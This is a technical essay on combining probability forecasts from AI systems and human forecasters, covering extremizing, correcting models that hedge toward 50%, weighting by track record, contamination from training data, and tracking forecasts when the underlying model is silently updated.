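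Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied their method to 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. These are some of the Brier scores, all with Metaculus's recency weights:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.116 |
| Log-odds mean, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 |
| Neyman–Roughgarden factor, away from 50% | 0.111 |
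| Neyman–Roughgarden factor, away from 36% | 0.106 |

The factor from theory did as well as the one Sevilla tuned on the same questions, which is good evidence that extremizing helped this crowd. The last row is less convincing because 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved Yes. Sevilla acknowledges this and recommends the method only where that share is fairly stable over time.

Recency weighting improved the score more than extremizing did. The log-odds mean scored 0.130 without recency weights. Adding the weights improved that by 0.014, and extremizing then improved it by another 0.005.

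The theory also fits event forecasts only loosely, since Neyman and Roughgarden studied estimates of a quantity and Sevilla extended their result to log-odds. Commenting on a draft, Neyman questioned what the starting point means for a forecast of an event and argued that the factor should ultimately come from data. In a comment below Sevilla's post, he added that forecasters who agree closely probably share more information, so extremizing their average makes less sense.

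A worst-case factor is useful when we know nothing about the overlap. But if we have measured an *r* of 0.8 among a set of AI forecasters, the factor should be at most 1.25.

### Calibrating a forecaster that hedges

Alur and colleagues nevertheless found that a large factor improved their AI forecasts. They attribute this to language models' tendency to hedge toward 50%, which may come from companies training them on human ratings of their answers. A model might give 60% when the evidence justifies 85%, or give only 95% for something already certain because "unexpected things might happen."

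Their remedy is Platt scaling, which in its general form multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and adds another. They use only the multiplication, with Neyman and Roughgarden's √3 as the number, so the calculation is the same as extremizing. They compared several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions, with ten forecasts per question:

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (plain mean) | 0.1140 |
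| Log-odds mean, extremized by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Plain mean, Platt scaling by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling fitted on an older set of questions | 0.1104 |

Scaling by √3 gained 0.0064, more than the 0.0042 from averaging ten forecasts instead of using one, and about four times the gain from the supervisor model. Scaling by a factor fitted on an older set of questions gained only about half as much. In hindsight, the best factor for the system would have been 2.27, well above the 1.72 that suited the superforecasters.

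That would be surprising if we treated the ten runs as separate forecasters, because runs of one system should share most of their evidence and so need a factor near 1. Hedging is a better explanation, though each run chooses its own searches, so part of the gain may come from combining different findings. To check, we could fit the factor to single runs, then to averages of two, five and ten. If a single run already needs a large factor, the system hedges. If the factor starts near 1 and rises as more runs are averaged, the runs are adding separate evidence or averaging is removing noise.

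Cassi, by contrast, decided not to apply such a correction, and its system has since matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. In the first two Metaculus bot tournaments of 2025, recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016 on average. Yet many successful bot makers cap how extreme a forecast can be. Among the winners of the autumn 2025 tournament who answered a survey, 47% of the top 15 did so, compared with 29% of the bottom half.

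A cap and a correction for hedging can work together because they matter at different probabilities. Alur and colleagues found the largest gains from extremizing for forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Near 0 or 1, extremizing improves the score only slightly when the forecast is right and worsens it a lot when the forecast is wrong. For example, multiplying the log-odds of 95% by √3 gives 99.4%, which improves the log score by 0.05 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.1 if it doesn't. A forecaster can keep the gains in the middle and avoid that large loss by multiplying the log-odds first and then capping the resulting probability at, say, 97%.

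Extremizing by any factor worsens a forecast that is on the wrong side of 50%. A forecast of 40% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.36, and multiplying its log odds by √3 worsens the score to 0.45. Better research would help with such a question.

### Correcting the same caution twice

Correcting one AI system's hedging and extremizing a pool are different adjustments, even though both multiply log-odds. The hedging correction depends on how that system states its probabilities, while extremizing depends on how much separate evidence the forecasters have. Applying both multiplies their factors, so it is easy to overcorrect. If a system's raw forecast is 60%, multiplying its log-odds by √3 gives 67%. Pooling that forecast with similar ones and extremizing by another factor of √3 gives 77%.

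The mistake is most likely when the forecast comes from an outside company. Alur and colleagues' system corrects its forecasts before reporting them, and someone who downloads forecasts from several systems may not know which others do the same. It is worth asking for the raw forecasts, or at least recording which ones have already been adjusted.

To keep the two adjustments separate, we first average each forecaster's runs and calibrate that average on the forecaster's own resolved questions. Then we measure *r* between the calibrated forecasters and calculate the factor for the pool. Suppose five AI systems each forecast 60% and, based on its record, each needs a factor of √3. Calibration raises each forecast to 67%. If *r* is 0.8, the factor for a pool of five is 1.19, and the aggregate is 70%.

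We could instead leave the individual forecasts uncalibrated and fit one factor to the pooled forecast to correct both problems at once. This takes fewer steps, but the factor is valid only for that mix of forecasters. If we replace three models that hedge with three that don't, the factor will be too large. Calibrating each model separately lets us set new factors for the replacements and keep the others.

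### When duplicates raise the factor

A factor that depends on the number of forecasts can make the aggregate rise or fall simply because more forecasts have arrived. Suppose a dashboard uses the multiplier *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], assumes an *r* of 0.2, and counts every submission as a forecaster. Someone then submits run after run of a single model, all at 70%:

| Runs received | Dashboard shows |
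|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The average stays at 70% throughout, and so does the probability the evidence justifies, but anyone watching the chart would think good news was arriving. If the model had forecast 30%, the same runs would have taken the dashboard down to 2%. The rule passes the shuffle test because the final figure depends only on the number of forecasts and their values. The problem is that the figure changes as identical forecasts are added, which doesn't happen with a plain average.

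Merging each forecaster's runs before counting prevents the worst overcounting. But two versions of the same model may still be near-copies, and adding the second raises *n* as much as adding a person would. In principle, we can replace the single *r* with a separate correlation for every pair, so that an exact duplicate adds nothing. With ten forecasters, that requires estimating 45 correlations, which takes far more resolved questions than most people have.

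A simpler protection is to set the factor before the question opens and keep it fixed while forecasts arrive. This loses little accuracy when the forecasters are similar. At an *r* of 0.8, the right factor is 1.15 for three forecasters and 1.25 for a hundred, so a pool averaging 70% should end up at 73% with three forecasters and 74% with a hundred. With a fixed factor of 1.2, the aggregate is 73% and changes only when the average forecast changes.

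## Weighting and selecting forecasters by past accuracy

Equal weighting counts the worst forecaster in a pool as much as the best. Skill weighting gives more weight to forecasters with better past scores. A simpler alternative is to select the best few and weight them equally. Both methods assume that forecasters who did well before will do well again.

### Track records in human tournaments

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the main large test with human forecasters. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. As in the 2012 study by Ungar and colleagues, the researchers randomly assigned them to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities in polls, alone or in teams.

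The markets again beat the plain mean of the polls but lost to adjusted team polls. This time the adjustments gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls had their biggest advantage early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

The published comparison applies all three adjustments together, so we can't tell how much the skill weights contributed. The weights were based on people's behaviour in the tournament as well as their accuracy, as Atanasov explains in Penn Almanac's *prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*. The study left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Skill weights might have helped more in a crowd that included them, because its members would have differed more in skill.

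A new forecaster has no record of past accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied what else could predict accuracy, with 326 volunteers who answered geopolitical questions in 2018. Before the tournament, the volunteers spent about 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Test scores, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. The tests were useful while few questions had resolved, but past accuracy became the better predictor as more questions resolved.

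Even then, past accuracy was only a rough guide to later accuracy. Himmelstein and colleagues split the tournament's 188 questions into the first 94 to resolve and the last 94. People's scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. At 0.4, we would expect someone who was one standard deviation better than average in the first half to be only 0.4 standard deviations better in the second. By a standard formula from test theory, each half would need six times as many questions to raise the correlation from 0.4 to 0.8.

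Arrival order can distort these records. Questions usually get easier as their resolution date approaches, so someone who always answers in the last week will look more skilled than someone who answers in the first. One of the scoring methods in the paper corrects for this by fitting an equation to all the forecasts at once:

accuracy = average + forecaster's skill + ease of the question + *b* × ln(time left) + error

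The fitted skill term compares forecasters as if they had all answered the same questions at the same time. Scoring AI forecasters in a pool that stays open for months requires a similar correction, unless they all answer on the same dates.

Metaculus used to publish, alongside its community prediction, a forecast that gave more weight to users with better records. It beat the plain crowd median by only a small margin, and Metaculus has since retired it. The crowd was already hard to beat; according to Metaculus, the community prediction has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

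### The Metaculus bot tournaments

Metaculus's tournaments for bots test selection more directly. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes, so no bot gained an advantage by answering days after the others.

Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions given to the bots. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period. Metaculus hid each group's forecasts from the other.

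To choose a bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the professionals did not answer and took the top ten. The team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' forecasts. Using separate questions was important because some of the 173 bots would score well on any 99 questions by luck, so a team chosen on the questions used to test it would have looked better than it was.

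The team scored −1.25 points per question against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Past accuracy identified good bots, though imperfectly. In the published rankings, six of the ten bots on the team were also among the ten best on the 99 shared questions. Ten bots picked at random would have included fewer than one of the ten best on average.

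Metaculus also tried other team sizes. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots all scored about −2. The four-bot team had the best score, but the differences between these teams were too small to rank them. Beyond ten bots, scores fell as teams grew, then levelled off at around fifty bots.

The summer round showed the same pattern, with −0.26 for the top ten and −12.08 for all 274 bots. Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. The top ten's improvement since spring was not statistically significant.

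### When another forecaster makes the pool worse

The large teams did worse because they added weaker bots. In a median of all 173 bots, the ten best supplied less than 6% of the forecasts. Correlated errors alone can't explain the decline, because adding a forecaster never makes the average worse in expectation if it is as accurate as the others and its errors correlate with theirs to the same degree.

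We can calculate how much weaker a new forecaster can be before it harms an equally weighted mean. Suppose the pool has *n* forecasters with the same Brier score, *B*, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. Assume that no one's forecasts are too high or too low on average. From the formula for correlated errors, the pool's Brier score is

*V* = *B* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

Let the newcomer's Brier score be *N*, and let its errors also have correlation *r* with everyone else's. Its covariance with each member is then *r*√(*BN*). The mean of all *n* + 1 forecasts has a Brier score of

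[*n*²*V* + 2*nr*√(*BN*) + *N*] / (*n* + 1)²

The newcomer helps if this is below *V*. Solving for *N* gives the largest amount by which its Brier score can exceed the members':

| Forecasters already in the pool | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138% | 70% | 23% |
| 3 | 70% | 28% | 8% |
| 10 | 31% | 9% | 2% |

Suppose ten forecasters each have a Brier score of 0.150, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, close to the 0.77 that Spiro found between three models. An eleventh forecaster would improve the mean forecast only if it scored about 0.153 or better. If the correlation were 0.2, a score as bad as 0.196 would be enough. A less accurate forecaster can still help if its errors differ from those of the existing members, which is why Grok 4 was in Aitchison and colleagues' best team.

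Metaculus used medians and a logarithmic score, so these limits apply only approximately to its tournaments. The limits still show why a pool of similar AI forecasters should be small unless many of them are about equally good.

### Ranking the best ten

The spring results offer little support for going further and giving the first-placed bot more weight than the tenth. The top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide on average, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 for each score. Luck alone could produce differences of this size among ten equally good bots.

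Short records are even less reliable. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, so a bot that answers few questions can't rank highly. One bot, futuresearch, finished 41st in spring because it answered only 51 questions, even though its average score would have put it in the top five. Ranking by total score makes sense for awarding prizes, but someone choosing a pool may want to include a promising newcomer.

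A common solution is to pull each bot's average towards the average of the whole field, by an amount that depends on the length of its record:

adjusted score = [*n* / (*n* + *k*)] × average score

In this formula, *n* is the number of questions the bot has answered, and zero is the field's average. The constant *k* is the variance due to luck on a single question divided by the variance in true skill between bots. The confidence intervals imply that luck on a single question has a standard deviation of about 36 points. If true skill has a standard deviation of 6 points, *k* is 36²/6² = 36.

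A bot that averages 18 points over 51 questions has an adjusted score of 10.6. One that averages 14 points over 290 questions has 12.5, so it ranks higher despite its lower average. A bot with no record gets zero, the same as an average bot. The 6-point figure is a guess, but we can estimate it from a past tournament by checking how well bots' scores on one half of the questions predict their scores on the other half.

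### Learned weights on ForecastBench

We can fit the weights to resolved questions instead of choosing a formula for them. Peng and colleagues did this with forecasts that language models submitted to ForecastBench between July 2024 and June 2026. They wanted to know whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one, which would be useful when, for example, the strongest model is too expensive or cannot run on the user's own computers.

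The researchers chose one configuration from each model family to keep near-copies from filling the pool. They arranged 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, and the members of each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes/no questions. In each group, they used the forecaster with the best Brier score on the test questions as the benchmark and tried every pair of weaker forecasters, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They fitted each pair's weights on about half of the group's questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest.

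| Pooling rule | Groups with at least one successful pair | Successful pairs | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Weighted log-odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Plain mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Pairs combined with a weighted sum matched or beat the benchmark more than four times as often with learned weights as with equal weights. In 15 of the 16 groups, at least one pair came within 5% of the benchmark's Brier score even though neither member did so alone.

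The learned weights could not be negative, but they did not have to add up to 1, so they could also raise or lower the forecasts overall. If two models forecast 30% and 50%, their mean is 40%, but weights of 0.4 each give 32%. If both models usually overestimate the chance of events, as the models in Spiro's study did, lowering every forecast will improve the score even if neither model is better than the other. The log-odds version can't make this correction as easily because it always turns two forecasts of 50% into 50%, which may be part of why it did worse. But in a control experiment, Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating individual forecasters could not generally explain the gains.

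The figure of 11 groups is less useful to someone who has to choose a pair in advance, because a group counted as a success if any of its pairs (70 on average) beat the benchmark on the test questions. To measure what a user could expect, we would pick the best pair in each group on the training questions and see how often it beat the benchmark on the test questions. The finding that 28% of pairs were successful doesn't depend on identifying the best pair. That share may even be too low, because the benchmark was also the best of its group on the test questions and probably benefited from some luck.

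Larger pools added little. The number of groups with a successful pool rose from 11 to 12 when the researchers combined three forecasters with a weighted sum, then returned to 11 with four and five. Among the question categories they compared, learned weights worked especially well in finance. The best single forecasters there scored between 0.210 and 0.247, little better than always saying 50%, which left plenty of room for improvement. In politics, the best scored between 0.075 and 0.111.

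The researchers split the questions into training and test sets at random, so both sets covered the same two years. Some ForecastBench questions combine two events, such as rain in both of two cities, or rain in one but not the other. In the main experiment, the researchers assigned each of these variants to a set separately, so the weights could be fitted on one variant and tested on another about the same weather. In the experiments on finance and politics, they kept the variants together in the same set.

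### Better weights or less confidence?

Douven asked 15 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models had no search tools. Douven fitted weights for combining their forecasts on the 160 questions that resolved before September 2025, then tested those weights on the 94 that resolved later, after every model's training data had ended.

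One of the learned rules was logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the 15 forecasts into a probability. The other was a small neural network, which can also learn more complicated patterns.

| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Plain mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Logistic regression cut the plain mean's error by 23%, from 0.313 to 0.241. Always forecasting 50%, without using any of the 15 models, would have achieved seven-eighths of that improvement and also beaten the median. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme, which doesn't require knowing which models are better.

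Another result supports this explanation. Douven searched for a simple formula that behaves like the neural network and found one that uses only two models:

aggregate log-odds = Gemini Pro's probability − Claude Haiku's probability

The largest possible difference is 1, so this formula never gives a probability below 27% or above 73%. Whenever the two models agree, even at 95%, it gives 50%. Yet it scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as well as the logistic regression. The comparison is biased toward the formula, because Douven had used about half of those questions to find it.

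The learned weights do seem to capture some information that the plain mean missed. When each event that happened was paired with each that didn't, logistic regression gave the higher probability to the event that happened in 63% of pairs. The plain mean did so in 50%, no better than chance. Making every forecast less extreme can't change these percentages, because it leaves the forecasts in the same order. With 94 questions, though, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Logistic regression also beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them.

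Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the aggregate. Douven attributes this to the regression using their distinctive errors to correct the others. The size of a model's weight had almost no relationship with its accuracy. Models whose errors correlated less with the rest tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, but the rank correlation of 0.48 is not statistically significant with only 15 models. Regressions on highly correlated inputs also often produce negative weights by chance, especially when fitting 15 weights to only 160 questions.

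The plain mean with a single calibration factor, fitted on the same training questions, would be a better baseline than the plain mean alone. If learned weights can't beat this baseline, the pool needs calibration and weighting forecasters separately adds nothing.

### Scores that reward memory

Douven's data also show how a track record can mislead when models have seen the answers in training. Researchers call this contamination. Douven compared the average forecast of the ten larger commercial models with that of the five small ones, first on the study's original 208 questions, many of which had resolved before some models' training cutoffs:

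| Questions | Ten large models | Five small models | Small models' excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 208 | 0.254 | 0.345 | 35.8% |
| 94 after every cutoff | 0.312 | 0.340 | 8.9% |

The large models' Brier score was much worse on the uncontaminated questions, while the small models' hardly changed, so the later questions are unlikely to have been much harder. As a further check, Douven used only the 48 uncontaminated questions from the original set and found a gap of 13.4%.

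Individual models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 44% of those that resolved later. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place on the original questions to ninth on the uncontaminated ones, while the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Weighting the models by their original scores would have favored those that had memorized the most answers.

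The 160 questions that Douven used to fit the weights were also contaminated, meaning that models could have learned the answers in training. The test was still fair, because no model could have learned the answers to the 94 test questions that way. Weights fitted on uncontaminated questions might have done better.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this kind of contamination by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers. When we build a track record by running a model on old questions, we should count only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff. If the model has a search tool, it must also exclude anything published after the date of the simulated forecast.

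### Learning weights or choosing a few

The best weights depend on correlation as well as accuracy. Suppose forecasters A and B have Brier scores of *B*₁ and *B*₂, no overall bias, and errors with correlation *r*. If we write *c* for *r*√(*B*₁*B*₂), the weight on A that gives the lowest expected Brier score is

(*B*₂ − *c*) / (*B*₁ + *B*₂ − 2*c*)

If forecaster A has scored 0.10 and forecaster B 0.12, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, A should get 59% of the weight. At a correlation of 0.8, A should get 72%. Above 0.91, B's best weight is negative. AI forecasters whose errors are highly correlated therefore tend to have extreme optimal weights, and small mistakes in the measured scores can change those weights a lot.

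The next table shows what happens at a correlation of 0.8 in two cases, one where A really is better and one where both actually have a Brier score of 0.11 and A was only lucky.

| Weight on A | Pool's Brier score if A is better | Pool's Brier score if A was lucky |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0988 | 0.0990 |
| 61% | 0.0971 | 0.0995 |
| 72% | 0.0966 | 0.1012 |

Using the full learned weights gains 0.0022 if the difference is real and loses 0.0022 if it isn't. Moving halfway from equal weights to the learned ones keeps three-quarters of the gain and risks a quarter of the loss, which makes it a sensible default when the evidence is mixed.

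To judge whether A is really better than B, we subtract A's squared error from B's on each question they both answered. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.15, they would need about 225 shared questions before an average gap of 0.02 was twice its standard error. With only 30 or 40 questions, we can identify a very bad forecaster but can't determine whether A should get a weight of 61% or 72%.

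Peng and colleagues had at least 250 training questions for each weight in a pair, while Douven had about 11. Learned weights are likely to be reliable when there are hundreds of questions per weight and only a few forecasters, whose accuracy clearly differs and whose models don't change. With less data, it is better to drop the clearly weak forecasters, weight the rest equally and fit one calibration factor to their mean. The Metaculus results suggest keeping between two and ten forecasters. This simpler method will usually be the better choice for forecasts of AI progress, because few questions on that topic have resolved.

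When two candidates have similar records, we should choose the one whose errors correlate less with those of the rest of the pool. We can use the table of limits for newcomers to decide whether a less accurate forecaster is different enough to include.

### Testing weights in time order

The Metaculus bot team was chosen and tested on separate questions, but both sets came from the same weeks. Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions. The results show that bots that did well on some spring questions also did well on others that spring. But nobody could have picked the same team in January, because the questions used to choose it had not resolved yet. Peng and colleagues' random split has the same limitation.

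This can make a temporary advantage look like skill. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance to every question about whether a company's share price will rise, and another always says 50%. In spring, 65% of the shares rise, so the first forecaster scores 0.23 and the second 0.25. If we split the spring questions at random, the first forecaster will probably score better on both halves and receive a larger learned weight. We could not learn from the spring questions alone that this advantage will reverse in autumn, when only 40% of the shares rise and the first forecaster scores 0.28 while the second still scores 0.25.

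We test the weights on past forecasts month by month. At the start of each month, we set the weights using only questions that had resolved by then. We apply those weights to the questions that open during the month and score the results once they resolve. We then compare the average score with that of three simpler methods on the same questions: the plain mean of all forecasters, the plain mean of the few best forecasters to date, and that second mean adjusted by one calibration factor. We must also choose the few best forecasters and the calibration factor using only questions that had resolved by the start of the month.

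Looking at each month separately helps show whether the advantage of learned weights is likely to continue. If the advantage comes from one month, it may reflect a single run of related events, such as a stock market crash that affected dozens of questions. It is more likely to continue if learned weights do better in most months.

The test must use the forecasts each system made at the time. Running today's models on last year's questions would reintroduce contamination and give every system a record from before it existed. A pool's operator should therefore record each forecast's date and model version from the start, even if the pool uses equal weights for now.

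## When the model behind a forecaster changes

Recording the model version matters because an AI forecaster can keep its name while almost everything behind it changes. Its owner may move it to a new model, rewrite the prompt or switch search tools. A new model usually has a later training cutoff, so the forecaster has more recent information even before it searches. The company that serves the model can also change it without telling anyone.

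### Changes under a constant name

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unannounced change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under a name but delivers it differently. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Either way, users keep sending requests to the same name, and nothing in the replies reveals the change.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked what nine AI companies disclose. All nine offered names for specific versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek's general name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Asking for a specific version helps, but it doesn't rule out changes to hidden instructions, safety filters or the computing budget for each answer.

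A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

To detect a silent update, we can keep a set of control questions with saved evidence and rerun them every week without a search tool. Since the evidence stays the same, a shift in the forecasts larger than the usual variation between runs means that something else has changed.

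### Variation between identical runs

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five complete runs of a forecasting system on 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation between runs averaged 4.1 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with a smaller version. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), four models forecast whether cancer trials would be completed, and the typical standard deviation over six runs was about 2 points. But DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials.

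With a standard deviation of 4 points and 30 control questions, chance moves the average forecast by about 1 point from one week to the next. A shift of 3 points would be a clear warning. But a new model might raise half the forecasts and lower the other half, so we should also average the absolute changes. Chance alone would make this average about 4.5 points.

Data on how far forecasts move when the model changes are harder to find, because the news usually changes too. Ramdowar (2026), in *When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?*, used the archive of a company whose AI agents forecast share prices. For 203 stocks, Ramdowar compared each new forecast of the three-month return with the older forecast, carried forward to the new share price. The average change was 2.8 points over the two updates that kept the same version of Gemini and 3.2 over all three, which implies about 4.0 for the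 update that brought in a newer version. The company added new financial data at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the model.

### The leading model from season to season

Metaculus's in-house bots give a clearer view of model changes because their prompt has stayed much the same since 2024. Metaculus lists these high finishers from its bot tournaments:

| Season | Model | Place |
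|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
| First quarter of 2025 | o1 | 1st |
| Second quarter of 2025 | o3 | 2nd |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th |

A different model led the in-house bots in each of these seasons. Outside teams had learned to build better systems around the models, and the field had grown, so the drop to 18th doesn't mean that the models got worse.

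Newer models did not always score higher. Among the in-house bots in spring 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points at its high reasoning setting, below the 11.3 of its predecessor, GPT-5.1. The much older o3 averaged 8.5. At the standard setting, GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.1 by 6.5 to 4.6. Each score had a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points, so luck could explain all of these gaps.

The trend is clearer over longer periods. A review by Metaculus (2026) estimates that the best models gain about 0.9 points a month. It also cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. Access to recent articles reduced the decline but did not stop it. Refusing to upgrade would therefore keep a forecaster consistent but make it less accurate.

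### Separating news from the change of model

Suppose version A gives a milestone a 40% chance in January, and its replacement, version B, gives 55% in February. To find out how much of the 15-point rise comes from news, we rerun A on February's evidence. If A now gives 45%, the split is

news: 45 − 40 = 5 points

change of model: 55 − 45 = 10 points

"News" here includes anything A infers from the month that has passed, such as the milestone still not having happened.

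Each figure should be an average of several runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 5.7, so chance could easily produce the 5 points attributed to news. Averaging ten runs for each figure reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.8.

We could instead run B on January's evidence. Suppose it gives 52%:

| | January's evidence | February's evidence |
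|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40% | 45% |
| Version B | 52% | 55% |

Now the change of model accounts for 12 points and the news for 3. Both splits are correct, because rerunning A measures how much the news changed A's forecast, and rerunning B measures how much it changed B's.

Models can respond very differently to the same news. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) gave four models the same prompt and search setup and had them estimate US inflation for March 2026 before the official release. After new information came out on April 8, GPT-5 raised its estimate and finished at 3.3%, the official figure. The smaller of two Qwen models stayed near 2.65% all week and finished 0.6 percentage points too low. The researchers did not record what each model searched for, so the smaller Qwen model may have missed the new information or failed to use it.

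Two models can also give different splits even when they treat the news as equally strong evidence. Suppose the news moves model A's forecast from 2% to 4%, and model B forecasts 20% after the news. If the news shifted B's log-odds by the same amount as A's, B would have forecast 11% before it. The news therefore accounts for 2 percentage points when measured with A and 9 when measured with B. Subtracting log-odds instead of percentages removes this discrepancy.

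Running B on January's evidence can also mislead us if B's training data extends past January. The data may include what happened next, and some of the effect of that news will then look like the effect of changing the model. Telling B to ignore the later information does not reliably fix this. Metaculus's review cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to act as if they lacked information they had. Companies usually stop collecting training data months before a release, so this leak is unlikely over a single month, but it is a serious risk when we rerun a new model on evidence from a year ago.

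Even without that leak, B's training data may include events from last summer that are missing from both A's training data and January's search results. The calculation would count the effect of those events as part of the model change, although it comes from older information that A lacked. For these reasons I would report the split from rerunning A and use the one from B only as a check.

If the owner changed the prompt or search tool at the same time, we need extra runs that change one component at a time.

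### What to do with the ten points

One reason to accept B's 55% is that newer models tend to forecast better and know more. Someone deciding today whether to prepare for the milestone needs the most accurate probability available. But switching models is not evidence that the milestone is closer, so someone who treats a 10-point rise as a warning would get a false alarm on the day of the upgrade. A dashboard can serve both people by showing 55%, marking the date of the switch, and reporting that news accounts for 5 points of the rise.

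If A is still available, the best forecast may lie between 45% and 55%. With both versions using February's evidence, the earlier formula for weighting two forecasters becomes

weight on B = ½ + *G* / (2*D*)

*G* is the amount by which B's Brier score is lower than A's, and *D* is the average squared gap between their forecasts. If the result is above 1, we use B alone. We can measure *D* immediately because it doesn't depend on outcomes, and we can take a rough value of *G* from a public leaderboard.

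Suppose the two versions typically differ by 10 points, so *D* is 0.01. Bastani and colleagues found that the best Brier score among the language models on ForecastBench improved by 0.015 in a year. If B is half a year newer, *G* might be 0.0075. B then gets 87.5% of the weight, and the combined forecast is 54%. But the ForecastBench figure comes from comparing models from different companies, and a single upgrade may improve the score by much less. With a *G* of 0.002, B gets 60% of the weight and the combined forecast is 51%. If the versions are equally accurate, each gets half the weight.

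### Overlap periods

During an overlap period, the old and new versions answer the same questions from the same evidence. With 50 open questions, one day is enough to measure how far their forecasts typically differ. Comparing their accuracy takes much longer. Under the earlier assumption that the difference in squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15, confirming an advantage of 0.0075 would take about 1,600 resolved questions. An overlap of a few weeks can reveal that the new version misreads deadlines or ignores major news, but it will rarely confirm that the new version is more accurate.

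While both versions are running, the pool should count them as one forecaster. Otherwise the upgrade temporarily doubles that forecaster's weight. Phasing B in gradually spreads the jump over time without removing it. Over ten weeks, the 10 points would look like a steady rise of a point a week, which is easier to mistake for news than a single marked jump.

When a provider announces that it will retire A, we should run both versions on every open question before the deadline and save the results. If A has already been retired, another company may still offer it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. That copy may behave differently, since hosts can add their own filters or run a model at lower numerical precision, but we can use control questions to check. If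 a model's weights are downloadable, the pool's operator can avoid the problem by keeping a copy.

If A is no longer available, we can use the forecasters whose models did not change as a comparison. If five of them started near 40% and rose by an average of 4 points between January and February, we might attribute 4 of the 15 points to news and 11 to the change of model. This assumes that A's forecast would also have risen by 4 points. If every forecaster in the pool changed models at once, it is better to start a new line on the chart and make no claim about the rise.

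### How much of A's record B should inherit

Giving B all of A's record ignores the change, while giving it none treats B as an unknown bot. Shrinkage offers a compromise. It starts B at a fraction *h* of A's adjusted score and gives B's own results more influence as they accumulate:

B's adjusted score = [*n* × B's average + *k* × *h* × A's adjusted score] / (*n* + *k*)

As before, zero is the average of the field and *n* is the number of questions B has answered. The fraction *h* is the correlation between the skill of old versions and that of their replacements. Because A's record is evidence about B's skill, we can move away from the starting value more slowly, so *k* changes from 36, its value without inheritance, to 36/(1 − *h*²).

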